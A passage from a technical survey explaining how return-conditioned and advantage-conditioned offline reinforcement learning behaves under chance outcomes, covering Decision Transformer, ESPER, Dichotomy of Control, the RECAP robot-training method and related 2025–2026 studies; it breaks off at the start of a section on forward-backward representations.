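The data also includes lost gambles, but an episode where the small gamble fails loses an average of 6 points, so training associates those episodes with a return of about −6. Every small gamble in the episodes labelled 1 was won, so among those episodes the gamble looks exactly as good as the safe action.

More data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. In 300 recorded games, about 100 are safe and 50 are winning small gambles. In 3 million games, the numbers are about 1 million and 500,000. In both cases, a third of the games that returned 1 are gambles, and a bigger network would only learn that fraction more precisely. When Paster and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on 100,000 recorded steps, it averaged −0.02 with the best target they could find.

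Always taking the policy's most probable action would select the safe action here, but that result depends on how often the recorded player chose each action. If the player had taken the small gamble four times as often as the safe action, two-thirds of the games that returned 1 would be gambles, and the most probable action would be to gamble.

### What return conditioning computes

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. Let β be the behaviour policy, s the state, a the action and g the target return. The probability that the recorded player takes a and then gets g can be written in two ways:

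β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) · P(a | s, g)

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training produces P(a | s, g), so the steered policy is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The fraction compares how often the action leads to the target with how often the recorded player reaches it overall. In the gambling game the player gets a return of 1 half of the time, so the fraction is 2 for the safe action, 1 for the small gamble and 0 for the large one. The small gamble therefore keeps exactly the share it had in the data. (The same formula raises the probability of actions that exploited a faulty reward, which a later section covers.)

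The formula does not include an action's average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a high target selects actions with a high upper tail instead of a high expectation. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case. One action returns 100 points with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 10. With a target of 100, the policy always chooses the first action and averages 1 point. A recorded player who chose each action half of the time would average 5.5 points, so steering towards the highest recorded return does much worse than that player did.

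A target of 10 would fix this, but the recorded returns include both 10 and 100, and a user cannot tell from them which one the policy can reliably repeat.

Sometimes no target works. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, each game ends in a win or a loss, so those are the only two targets in the data. Suppose the recorded player chose a good action, which wins 90 per cent of the time, in 10 per cent of games, and a bad action, which wins 10 per cent of the time, in the rest. Out of 100 games, 9 are wins with the good action and 9 are wins with the bad one. A policy told to win will therefore choose each action half the time and win half of its games, when always choosing the good action would win 90 per cent.

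### Conditioning on success alone

The coin flip is still a big improvement on the recorded player, who won 18 per cent of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. If each episode simply succeeds or fails, and the policy exactly copies what the player did in the successful ones, it never does worse than the player. For a single decision, the relative improvement is

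(new success rate − old success rate) / old success rate = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / old success rate)²

with the standard deviation weighted by how often the player chose each action. In longer episodes the improvement is at least this large at every state. For the example above the right-hand side is about 1.78, which takes 18 per cent to 50.

The method changes a policy conservatively, and sometimes hardly at all. In Russo's example, a player chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success raises the player's success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain.

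The guarantee doesn't cover the 100-point long shot, because the user wants a high average return and reaching 100 is only a proxy for that. Russo warns that a return threshold can make the improvement larger but may also move the policy away from the true objective. If the user only cares about passing a test, success is the objective, so conditioning on it is safe but slow.

Repeating the procedure makes up for much of the caution. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study a version that computes new values for the current policy in every round and then multiplies each action's probability by

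average return after the action / average return from the state

When outcomes are either success or failure, this is the same as conditioning on success. They prove that for a broad class of tasks, including tasks that involve chance, it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In the game with the 90 and 10 per cent actions, the odds of choosing the good action rise over three rounds from 1:9 to 1:1, then 9:1, then 81:1, so the policy ends up choosing it almost 99 per cent of the time. For Russo's near-tie, reaching 99 per cent takes about 230 rounds. In practice, each round of a longer task needs fresh episodes from the latest policy, which an offline learner can't collect.

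### When the policy is guaranteed to reach its target

The previous section gave Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for a policy trained on unlimited data:

average shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here α is the chance that the recorded behaviour reaches the target, ε is the chance of an unusual reward or next state at any step, and H is the number of steps. The guarantee therefore holds only if the target occurs in the data and the task is nearly deterministic, though the starting state can be random. The target must also be consistent, meaning that it falls by exactly the reward earned at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer's loop.

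The terms of the bound show how luck contributes to the loss. One factor of H is the number of steps at which something unusual can happen, and the other is the most an episode can lose, since each reward lies between 0 and 1. The 2 accounts for unusual events while the policy is running.

The term ε/α accounts for luck in the recorded episodes. If an unusual event happens in 1 per cent of episodes (ε) and 2 per cent of episodes reach the target (α), the event could be behind half of the episodes that the policy learns to copy. A higher target usually has a smaller α, so luck could account for a larger share of those episodes.

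Asking for a high return can fail badly even when a task is very predictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare an action that always returns slightly less than 1 with a gamble that rarely returns 1 and otherwise returns 0. Suppose the safe action returns 0.99 and the gamble returns 1 in 1 per cent of cases. Only the gamble ever returns exactly 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. With a target of 0.99, it would choose the safe action and average 0.99.

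The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in long episodes. With 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, it limits the shortfall to 100 points only if surprises occur less than about once in 120,000 steps. This is the worst case, and a robot that recovers from a small slip will lose far less. In a fully deterministic task, the policy is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return and that return occurs in the data.

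### Good episodes can be too rare

That result assumes unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a deterministic task in which the data needed grows exponentially with episode length. The first move leads to a good branch or a poor one. On the good branch, each correct move earns 1 point, but the recorded player makes it only 10 per cent of the time. On the poor branch, a correct move earns half a point, and the player makes it half the time.

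To collect k points, the player needs k correct moves in a row on the good branch or 2k on the poor one. The probabilities are proportional to

good branch: 0.1^k

poor branch: 0.5^(2k) = 0.25^k

For 3 points, these are 0.001 and about 0.016. A policy with a target of 3 therefore takes the poor branch about 94 per cent of the time. This happens because the player was better at the poor branch, not because of any chance event in the environment.

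Only a return above H/2 indicates the good branch, because the poor branch can't yield that much. The recorded player gets such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2). For a 20-step episode, that is at most one in ten billion, so no realistic dataset would contain an example.

Older offline methods that use dynamic programming, such as CQL, avoid this problem. They estimate the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, so they need examples of each good action but not of a whole good episode.

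### Joining good parts of different episodes

For the same reason, return conditioning generally can't combine the good start of one episode with the good finish of another, an ability researchers call *stitching*. Suppose one set of recorded episodes goes from a starting point to a crossroads and then the wrong way, for a return of 0. Another set begins at the crossroads and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. Together they cover the whole route, but no episode from the starting point returned 1, so the data doesn't show what a policy given that target should do there.

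Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether networks would generalise across this gap in a simple maze. Decision Transformer failed completely, because it takes the recent history as input and every recorded episode with a history like its own had continued past the turn to the goal. A simpler return-conditioned network that saw only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming, but the target had little to do with its success. It was copying the most common first move, which happened to lead the right way. When the researchers added episodes that set off in a different direction, it failed as well.

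Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that the problem can remain even when every action in every state appears in a deterministic dataset. A network that sees only the current state trains on states, actions and returns-to-go. Two games with different rewards can produce identical records of that kind, so no such network can be right about both. To fix this, they train a second network to predict what happens after each action, use it to generate new episodes, and train the return-conditioned policy on those. The joined route then appears as a complete episode, as long as the simulated player sometimes takes it.

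They also found that return conditioning has an advantage in one family of tasks. A fixed-size network can represent the best return-conditioned policy for these tasks, while Q-learning (a standard dynamic-programming method) needs a network that grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Resetting the target at every step

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R²CSL, which achieves some stitching by dropping the requirement of a consistent target. At each step, it sets the target to the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from the old target.

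Suppose two recorded episodes pass through the same middle state. Episode A earns 5 points before that state and 4 after it, and episode B earns 0 before and 8 after. The best recorded total is 9, so a policy given 9 as its target return starts like A and earns 5. Decision Transformer would then lower the target to the remaining 4 and finish like A, for a total of 9. R²CSL instead sets the target to 8, the best return recorded from the middle state, and finishes like B, for a total of 13.

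It can still miss the best route. If A had earned only 1 point after the middle state, its total would be 6, and the policy would start like B and finish with 8. An extended version fixes this by relabelling the data before training, changing the return of A's first action to 5 + 8 = 13 because the data includes a way to earn 8 from the middle state. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task with H steps, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that the recorded actions allow. With that many rounds, the method is close to dynamic programming.

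Resetting the target also helps explain how Decision Transformer joined pieces of different walks in the previous section's shortest-path experiment. The model also set a new target at each step of that experiment.

The practical gains from R²CSL are uneven. On the nine robot datasets, a simple return-conditioned network totalled between 491 and 524 points with three fixed rules for choosing the target return, and R²CSL raised this to about 600. With Decision Transformer, R²CSL raised the total only from 673 to 688. In a medium-sized maze for a four-legged robot, which requires a lot of stitching, Decision Transformer scored 0 and its R²CSL versions scored about 3, while QT, which uses value estimates, scored 59.

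Liu and colleagues call chance an open problem for this family of methods. Resetting the target could make the problem worse, since the highest recorded return from a state is often the luckiest. In the example with the 100-point long shot, R²CSL would set the target to 100. The user also no longer chooses the score, so the method is useful for getting strong play but not a particular level of play.

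### ESPER: asking for an average

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, still lets the user set a target return, but the target refers to a group's average return instead of a single episode's return. ESPER groups episodes by behaviour and labels each episode with its group's average. It has three stages.

1. A network assigns each recorded episode to a cluster.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
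3. A return-conditioned policy trains as usual, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, there is ideally one cluster for each of the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. Wins and losses from the same gamble share a label, so only the safe action matches a target of 1.

The hard part is to find clusters that reflect what the player did but not how lucky the player was. ESPER trains the clustering network to minimise

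−β₁ · log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ · log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

The weights β₁ and β₂ balance two parts of the objective. The first rewards clusters that help predict the player's actions, and the second penalises clusters that help a rival network predict what the environment does next. If one cluster held only winning gambles, the rival network could use it to predict a win, and the penalty would increase.

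The theory behind this is a condition on what a user can reliably ask for. A policy trained in this way always achieves a goal exactly when, for the recorded data,

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal achieved)

Learning that the player achieved the goal must not change the odds of anything the environment does. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling game because it implies that the player won any gamble they took.

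Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling game and two harder tasks, with three training runs each. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that 20 per cent of the time it fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a strong player, and half from a player who drops every piece in that column, hoping the opponent won't block it. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player gets 1 point for building a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

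| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Suppose that in Connect Four the strong player always wins and the hopeful player wins only when the opponent fails to block. A sixth of all recorded wins are then lucky, and the formula predicts an average of about 0.73 for a policy that copies the winners in proportion to their wins. Decision Transformer's score is close to that. A simpler return-conditioned network scored only 0.24, while ESPER scored 0.99 with either kind of network.

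ESPER also made the target more useful for steering. In 2048, a user could set the win rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. Training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 per cent of them brought ESPER's results closer to its targets but did not help Decision Transformer. The two methods performed similarly on the nearly deterministic robot tasks, as expected, because there is no reason to average different episodes together when luck plays no part.

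ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be sensitive to training settings. Yang and colleagues point out that it can also miss luck that affects only the reward, because it looks for luck in the next state. They add that it can blend two very different behaviours if their average returns are equal.

They also found an error in the original proof. In a game of two moves, each 0 or 1, a cluster might hold the episodes 0-0 and 1-1. A policy that can't remember its first move will choose 0 or 1 at random both times, so half of its episodes will be 0-1 or 1-0, which aren't in the cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy with memory.

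### Dichotomy of Control: removing luck from the signal

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned summary of the episode's future, z. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from z, so z has to describe what the player was going to do. Two constraints keep luck out of it:

I(reward; z | history, action) = 0

I(next state; z | history, action) = 0

I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Given the history and the current action, z must not help predict the reward or the next state. For the 100-point long shot, z may indicate that the player took the gamble but not whether it succeeded.

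Another network, V, learns the average return for each z. At test time the program draws many candidates for z and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. A user who wanted a lower return could presumably pick the candidate with the closest prediction, but the paper's method always picks the highest. If the constraints hold exactly and the networks have learned the data perfectly, the policy's true average return equals V's prediction, even if the task isn't nearly deterministic.

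Yang and colleagues ran the win-or-lose game in which no target return works, using 1,000 recorded choices. Return conditioning and imitating only the winning games both picked between the two actions at random, with equal probability. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every setting they tried.

The Dichotomy of Control paper also used FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice where a move sometimes goes sideways. When the recorded player made a random move 30 per cent of the time, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 70 per cent, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. Dichotomy of Control also did better on simulated robots with noise added to their movements, especially the more complex robots. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't solve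 stitching.

### Which tasks are predictable enough?

Paster and colleagues describe the usual tests, Atari games and simulated robots, as deterministic or nearly so. Decision Transformer's scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how it performs when outcomes depend on luck. The steering errors of Q-ALIGN DT and its rivals on the simulated robots are weak evidence for the same reason.

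Asking for a high return also works well when a language model writes a single answer. Russo notes that each new word is added to the text, so the environment contributes no randomness. With a rule-based check, such as a reliable unit test, a response that passed once will pass again. The same response may get a different result if the score comes from a judge whose verdict varies, or if the outcome depends on a person's reply.

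Paster and colleagues list conversation, driving and navigating an unfamiliar place among stochastic tasks. Some of the apparent randomness in these tasks is missing information. A driver who can't see around a corner may take it too fast ten times and get through safely because the road happened to be clear, and a policy that copies those trips will also take the corner too fast.

Opponents are another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may mean only that the opponent was weak. An earlier remedy, Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, labels actions with the return they would bring against the worst-case opponent. Those labels are accurate only if the game has no randomness, so they suit chess better than backgammon, which uses dice.

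Return conditioning can fail even in a deterministic task if the data doesn't suit it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming did far better than return conditioning in robot mazes with no randomness, because success depended on joining parts of different episodes. Decision Transformer did best on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen. The dataset had only 25 human demonstrations, but they were already good.

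## A robot policy told to act better than average

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control remove luck from the target by learning summaries of whole episodes. A simpler remedy is to give the policy the advantage as an input, which compares each action with what usually happens from the same situation. Kumar, Peng and Levine tried this in 2019, but only in small simulations. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied the idea to real robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

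Physical Intelligence's policy, π∗0.6, is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. According to the company, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time by copying human demonstrations, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a method for closing that gap by learning from the robot's own attempts. The policy receives a line of text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", instead of a target score. Both lines are used in training, but only the positive one is used at test time.

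### From one verdict per episode to a label for each action

After each attempt, people judge whether it was a success or a failure. The reward function needs no other information about the task:

r(t) = 0 at the last step of a successful attempt

r(t) = −C at the last step of a failed attempt

r(t) = −1 at every other step

C is a large constant that gives failed attempts a very low return. In a successful attempt, the return-to-go is the negative of the number of steps still needed, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. The same rule works for both the shirt and coffee tasks.

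A separate value network, V, predicts the return-to-go from the camera images and the instruction. It trains on all the data collected so far, so its prediction reflects how well that mixture of human operators and earlier policies usually does from the present situation. RECAP compares the predictions before and after a short stretch of movement:

A(t) = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V(t+N) − V(t)

N is 50 steps, which is about a second at the arms' rate of 50 commands per second. Suppose V is −400 at first, meaning that the robot usually needs another 400 steps. If V is −320 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot has gained 30 steps on its usual pace. If it drops the shirt and V falls to −450, the advantage is −100. (The real network scales its values to lie between −1 and 0.)

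The label is positive if A(t) > ε, where the threshold ε is set separately for each task. Amin and colleagues chose ε so that about 30 per cent of the demonstration data was positive during pre-training, and about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts during later training. For T-shirts and shorts, they labelled only 10 per cent as positive, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. "Positive" is therefore stricter than "better than average". Actions that a human operator took to correct the robot always count as positive, whatever the value network predicts.

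The policy then learns by ordinary imitation from all the data, including failures, with the label as part of its input. The engineers leave the label out 30 per cent of the time during training, so the network also learns how the robot behaves in general. The robot then makes new attempts, and the engineers retrain both networks on the enlarged dataset. Each time, they start from the pre-trained version instead of the latest one, which they found helps avoid drift.

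### How much luck the comparison removes

A shirt that happens to start in an easy position leads to a high return, and return conditioning would credit every action in the episode for it. The advantage subtracts V(t), which already accounts for the easy start. It also removes most of the effect of later luck, because V(t+N) replaces what happened more than 50 steps after t with a prediction of what usually happens.

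Luck within the 50 steps still fully affects the advantage estimate. If a poor grip happens to hold for that second, the action looks good. In the previous section's gambling example, where the only move ends the game, a winning small gamble would get exactly the same advantage as the safe action. Removing this luck requires estimating the action's own average result, the Q(s, a) of earlier sections. Amin and colleagues accept that such an estimator would be better in principle, but they chose the simpler one because it was reliable. During pre-training they used an even noisier version, in which N runs to the end of the episode, because it needs only one prediction per example.

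The value network's predictions can also be wrong. The formula subtracts one prediction from another, so an error that stays the same over the 50 steps cancels out, but an error that appears during the movement remains in the result. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a different estimator, describes a phone-assembly example in which estimates like RECAP's assigned a high advantage to a gripper that had closed on nothing. If that advantage passes the threshold, the policy learns the empty grasp as a good action.

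### Strengthening the label at test time

A user can make the policy favour "positive" actions more strongly without retraining it. Let π(a | o) be the policy's behaviour without a label, where o is what the robot observes, and let I stand for a positive label. The aim is to multiply each action's probability by its chance of earning a positive label, raised to a power β:

new π(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · P(I | o, a)^β

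The network doesn't output P(I | o, a), but Bayes' rule gives it in terms of two quantities that the network has learned:

P(I | o, a) = P(I | o) · π(a | I, o) / π(a | o)

P(I | o) is the same for every action, so it drops out, leaving

new π(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · (π(a | I, o) / π(a | o))^β

When β is 0, this is the unlabelled policy. When β is 1, the unlabelled probabilities cancel, leaving the policy with "positive" in its input.

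Take two actions that are equally likely without a label, and suppose the positive label changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 2, their weights are

0.5 · (0.8 / 0.5)² = 1.28

0.5 · (0.2 / 0.5)² = 0.08

The better action's share is 1.28 / 1.36, or about 94 per cent. The odds in its favour rise from 1:1 to 16:1, whereas β = 1 would give 4:1.

Real arm movements are continuous, so the program can't list them and multiply. π∗0.6 generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps, and at each step the network supplies a direction. *Guidance*, a technique from image generation, combines two of these directions:

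direction = unlabelled + β · (positive − unlabelled)

Amin and colleagues usually left β at 1 and raised it to between about 1.5 and 2.5 only where that helped. High values pushed movements towards the edge of what the policy had learned, which could make the robot too aggressive. Guidance also has no effect on the part of the model that predicts one token at a time. The team found it easier to get good results by raising the threshold ε before training. A user of π∗0.6 therefore has little to adjust at test time, and most of the steering happens earlier, when people decide what counts as success and where to set the threshold.

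### CFGRL, the earlier work on guidance

The formula comes from CFGRL, a method that Frans, Park and colleagues tested in simulation in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025). They proved that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative function that rises with the advantage cannot lower its expected return. This is because the old policy's average advantage is zero by definition, and moving probability towards actions with higher advantages can't reduce that average. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which no real system has.

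CFGRL labels an action positive if its advantage is at least zero. In theory β should then make no difference, because an action's chance of a positive label is either 0 or 1, and both stay the same when raised to a power. Frans and colleagues point this out, but found that raising β could still improve performance. The reason for β to matter is more straightforward in RECAP, which calculates each advantage from a single recorded future, so the same action can be positive on one occasion and negative on another.

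CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average score on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. In fitting a square part onto a peg, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, against 15.6 per cent for the next-best method. It did worse than another method in some mazes, and many scores varied widely between runs. Its practical advantage is that one trained network can be tried at several strengths, while the competing methods need a new training run for each strength.

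### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. Their main baseline was an earlier version of the same model, which had been pre-trained with advantage labels and trained to imitate demonstrations of the task but had not yet learned from its own attempts.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts for further training | Result |
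|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved; success above 90% |
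| Box assembly in a factory | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |

The final policy also beat the supervised π0.6 model and the pre-trained π∗0.6 on every task. Box assembly got slower after the first round before improving in the second, so judging the method by a single round can be misleading. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

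The new data for three of the four tasks included human corrections, so those gains have two sources. The T-shirt result is the best evidence that the robot can improve from its own attempts and success labels.

### Other ways to use the same advantages

The value network and the text label are separate parts of RECAP, so an engineer could use the advantages differently. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) imitates recorded actions but gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes actions with positive advantages more probable while limiting how much each update changes the policy.

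Amin and colleagues trained policies with AWR and PPO on the same data they had used for their final T-shirt policy. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the baseline. The AWR policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, and PPO was stable only with very small updates.

This result favours the text label, but the comparison wasn't quite even. AWR and PPO started from π0.6, which was pre-trained without advantage labels, while RECAP started from π∗0.6. PPO also works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, but here it had to learn from a fixed dataset.

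*STEAM* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison with AWR on a towel-folding task, using the same advantages, data and network for each method. Plain imitation succeeded 33.3 per cent of the time and AWR 73.3 per cent. Using a positive-or-negative label with guidance gave a success rate 19 percentage points higher than AWR. *STEAM* attributes this gap to the narrow range of its advantages, which means AWR still gives bad actions some weight, whereas a threshold keeps them out of the positive group entirely.

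### Getting the collar to face up

One experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that started flat on the table, in a position where the baseline policy often left the collar facing down. An attempt succeeded only if the collar was centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

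According to the paper's main text, this involved no human interventions or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result shows that a moderate amount of practice can remove a persistent fault, but the success labels may not explain all of the improvement.

The new criterion also took effect only after more training with new labels, because "positive", like a target return, means whatever the training labels measured.

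### What people still have to do

In RECAP, raters judge each episode on several quality measures, whereas preference training asks them to compare two behaviours. A rule combines these measures into a single success label, which covers up to 10,000 steps in a 200-second episode. The reward function, value network and threshold then turn that label into separate labels for the episode's actions without further human judgement.

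Correcting the robot takes much more skill, because an expert has to watch it, take over when it goes wrong and show it how to recover. Counting all of the expert's actions as positive assumes that they are good, but Amin and colleagues concede that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They also concede that taking over disrupts the task. People also have to reset the scene between attempts. The reward is automatic only in that a program computes it after a person has judged the outcome.

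### Does a policy pay attention to the label?

A network can learn to ignore an advantage, just as Decision Transformer can ignore its target. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) found this problem in policies that receive the advantage as a numerical input. Across 20 simulated tasks, replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates. Switching from a low to a high requested advantage changed the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did.

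Another drawback of requesting a specific numerical advantage is that it discourages better actions as well as worse ones. A "positive" label avoids this, but an action just above the threshold gets the same label as an outstanding one. Zhou and Levine think this loss of information is why CFGRL usually did worse than their method.

Their solution is to give the network two numerical requests, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋, and to guide the action by the difference:

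direction = unlabelled + w · (direction for y₊ − direction for y₋)

If the labels are the true advantages A plus normally distributed noise, a request for y multiplies an action's probability by a factor whose logarithm is proportional to −(y − A)². Subtracting the logarithm for a low request y₋ from the one for a high request y₊ cancels the A² terms, and the only remaining term that depends on the action is proportional to (y₊ − y₋) · A. A higher advantage then always makes an action more likely, whereas a single request favors actions with advantages close to y.

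Zhou and Levine also trained their network on several imagined actions for each situation, so that it could learn what difference the advantage makes. Their method did better overall than earlier ones on 26 simulated tasks, though too large a guidance weight hurt performance, as it does in RECAP. They did not test RECAP itself, which uses a stricter threshold and has its robots practice in repeated rounds.

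*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on a real robot. Its policy takes a number from 0 to 1 that describes how well a movement advances the task, and normally receives 1 at test time. In a towel-folding task, the policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with an input of 1 and 14 of 30 with an input of 0. The input therefore seems to matter, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few attempts.

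### Comparisons by other groups in 2026

Other papers soon adopted RECAP's recipe. *DistAL* (2026) uses the same two lines of text and also marks 30 per cent of actions as positive. *ROVE* (2026) applies a similar rule to humanoid robots, with the threshold at the 70th percentile. *SOP* (2026) reports that one RECAP policy trained on several tasks did almost as well as separate policies trained on each. Both had a 75 per cent success rate at restocking a freezer. At restocking an open cooler, the shared policy's rate was 80 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the separate policy.

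Filtering out poor data sometimes works better than labelling data by quality. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) tested three robot models that received a quality tag for each episode. Compared with plain imitation, the tags raised average success by about 1, 74 and 8 per cent in relative terms. For the model with the 8 per cent gain, filtering did better than tags in all four matched tests.

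Liufu and colleagues compared *RePO-VLA* with their own version of RECAP on pouring water and folding a towel. With 100 recovery episodes for training, RECAP succeeded 75 per cent of the time under normal conditions and *RePO-VLA* 70 per cent. When a person disturbed the robot, RECAP scored 60 per cent and *RePO-VLA* 65. Each method had only 10 attempts per task, so each gap is one attempt out of 20. Both did far better than the original imitation policy, which scored 35 per cent under normal conditions and 20 per cent when disturbed. The test covered only the offline part of RECAP, without further rounds of practice.

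RECAP did less well in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots that compared it with a method called FERT. FERT imitates only the robots' successful attempts. It uses failures to decide what to practise, by replaying successful stretches that resemble the moments before a failure. Both methods started from the same policies, which averaged 81 per cent success over five tasks. FERT raised the average to 97.3 per cent, 11.5 points above RECAP, which gained about 5 points. On packing a phone into its box, FERT raised success from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, while RECAP lowered it to 75.0.

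With 120 trials per policy, RECAP's apparent decline on phone packing is a difference of only five successes and could easily be chance. Its gap to FERT is much too large to explain that way. But this version of RECAP had one offline round of improvement and started from π0, an older model without advantage-labelled pre-training, while FERT kept updating its policy as new attempts came in. The study is stronger evidence for continual practice with a large fleet than against advantage labels. It also shows that a robot can improve a great deal from success labels without a value network, and without further human corrections once it has a good starting policy. With data from only eight robots, however, FERT made the policy worse on two tasks.

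Another possible weakness is that RECAP can label only what the robot has tried. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as mostly greedy, relying on random variation and human interventions to find new solutions. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the policy a token for one of several styles of movement found in human demonstrations, to make its practice attempts more varied. On four real tasks, this beat Evo-RL, a similar system of repeated offline training, by an average of 6.25 points. Each score comes from 20 attempts, so the average gap is about one success per task. The experiment did not include RECAP itself.

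## Controllers that accept a new reward function as a prompt

People had to label new attempts and retrain the policy to give RECAP a new criterion, such as a collar that faces up. A controller that takes the reward function as an input can switch tasks in seconds. The user doesn't need to specify a target return, because the controller acts to maximize the new reward. Researchers call this *zero-shot* reinforcement learning.

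A network can't take an arbitrary function as input, so these controllers use a sample of the reward function's values. The user's program computes the reward for a set of stored states, and a formula or a network compresses the results into a short vector, the *prompt* z. The policy then chooses actions based on the current state and z.

Imitation was enough to train Decision Transformer, but it isn't enough for these controllers because a recorded episode is rarely a good example of how to earn a different reward. The learner has to find better actions than the recorded ones for a wide range of reward functions, before any user has asked for them.

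### Functional Reward Encoding

A year before their work on CFGRL, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to turn 32 state-reward pairs into one vector, which serves as the prompt (*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*). During training, a second network predicts the rewards of eight other states from that vector alone. A penalty limits how much information the vector can carry, which favours encoding the rule behind the rewards over storing the 32 values.

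The researchers then freeze the transformer and train the policy on recordings that contain no rewards. At each training step they draw random reward functions, encode them, and use a standard offline form of Q-learning to improve the policy for those rewards. A third of the functions subtract a point per step until the robot reaches a randomly chosen state. Another third are weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state, with random weights, most of them zero. The rest are small neural networks with random weights, which produce more irregular patterns of reward.

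Frans and colleagues tested which of these functions mattered by training separate policies for a four-legged robot in a maze. Here are some of the scores, on a scale where 100 is best:

| Random rewards in training | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Follow a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Weighted sums only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Random networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 65.4 |
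| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

A policy trained only to reach goals was almost useless at moving in a given direction, so the controller can accept "any reward function" only if the function resembles those in its training mixture. Training on a broader mixture covers more tasks but makes the policy somewhat worse at reaching goals. On a fourth task, where the reward varied across the maze like random noise, no mixture scored above 24. Frans and colleagues call their choice of reward functions somewhat ad hoc.

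Across the maze, a simulated kitchen and two walking robots, the method averaged 57 with 32 reward samples, while the forward-backward method, described next, averaged 24 with 5,120. But forward-backward was clearly better at making the walking robots move at a given speed, scoring 64 and 51 against 34 and 20. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they encode rewards.

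### Forward-backward representations

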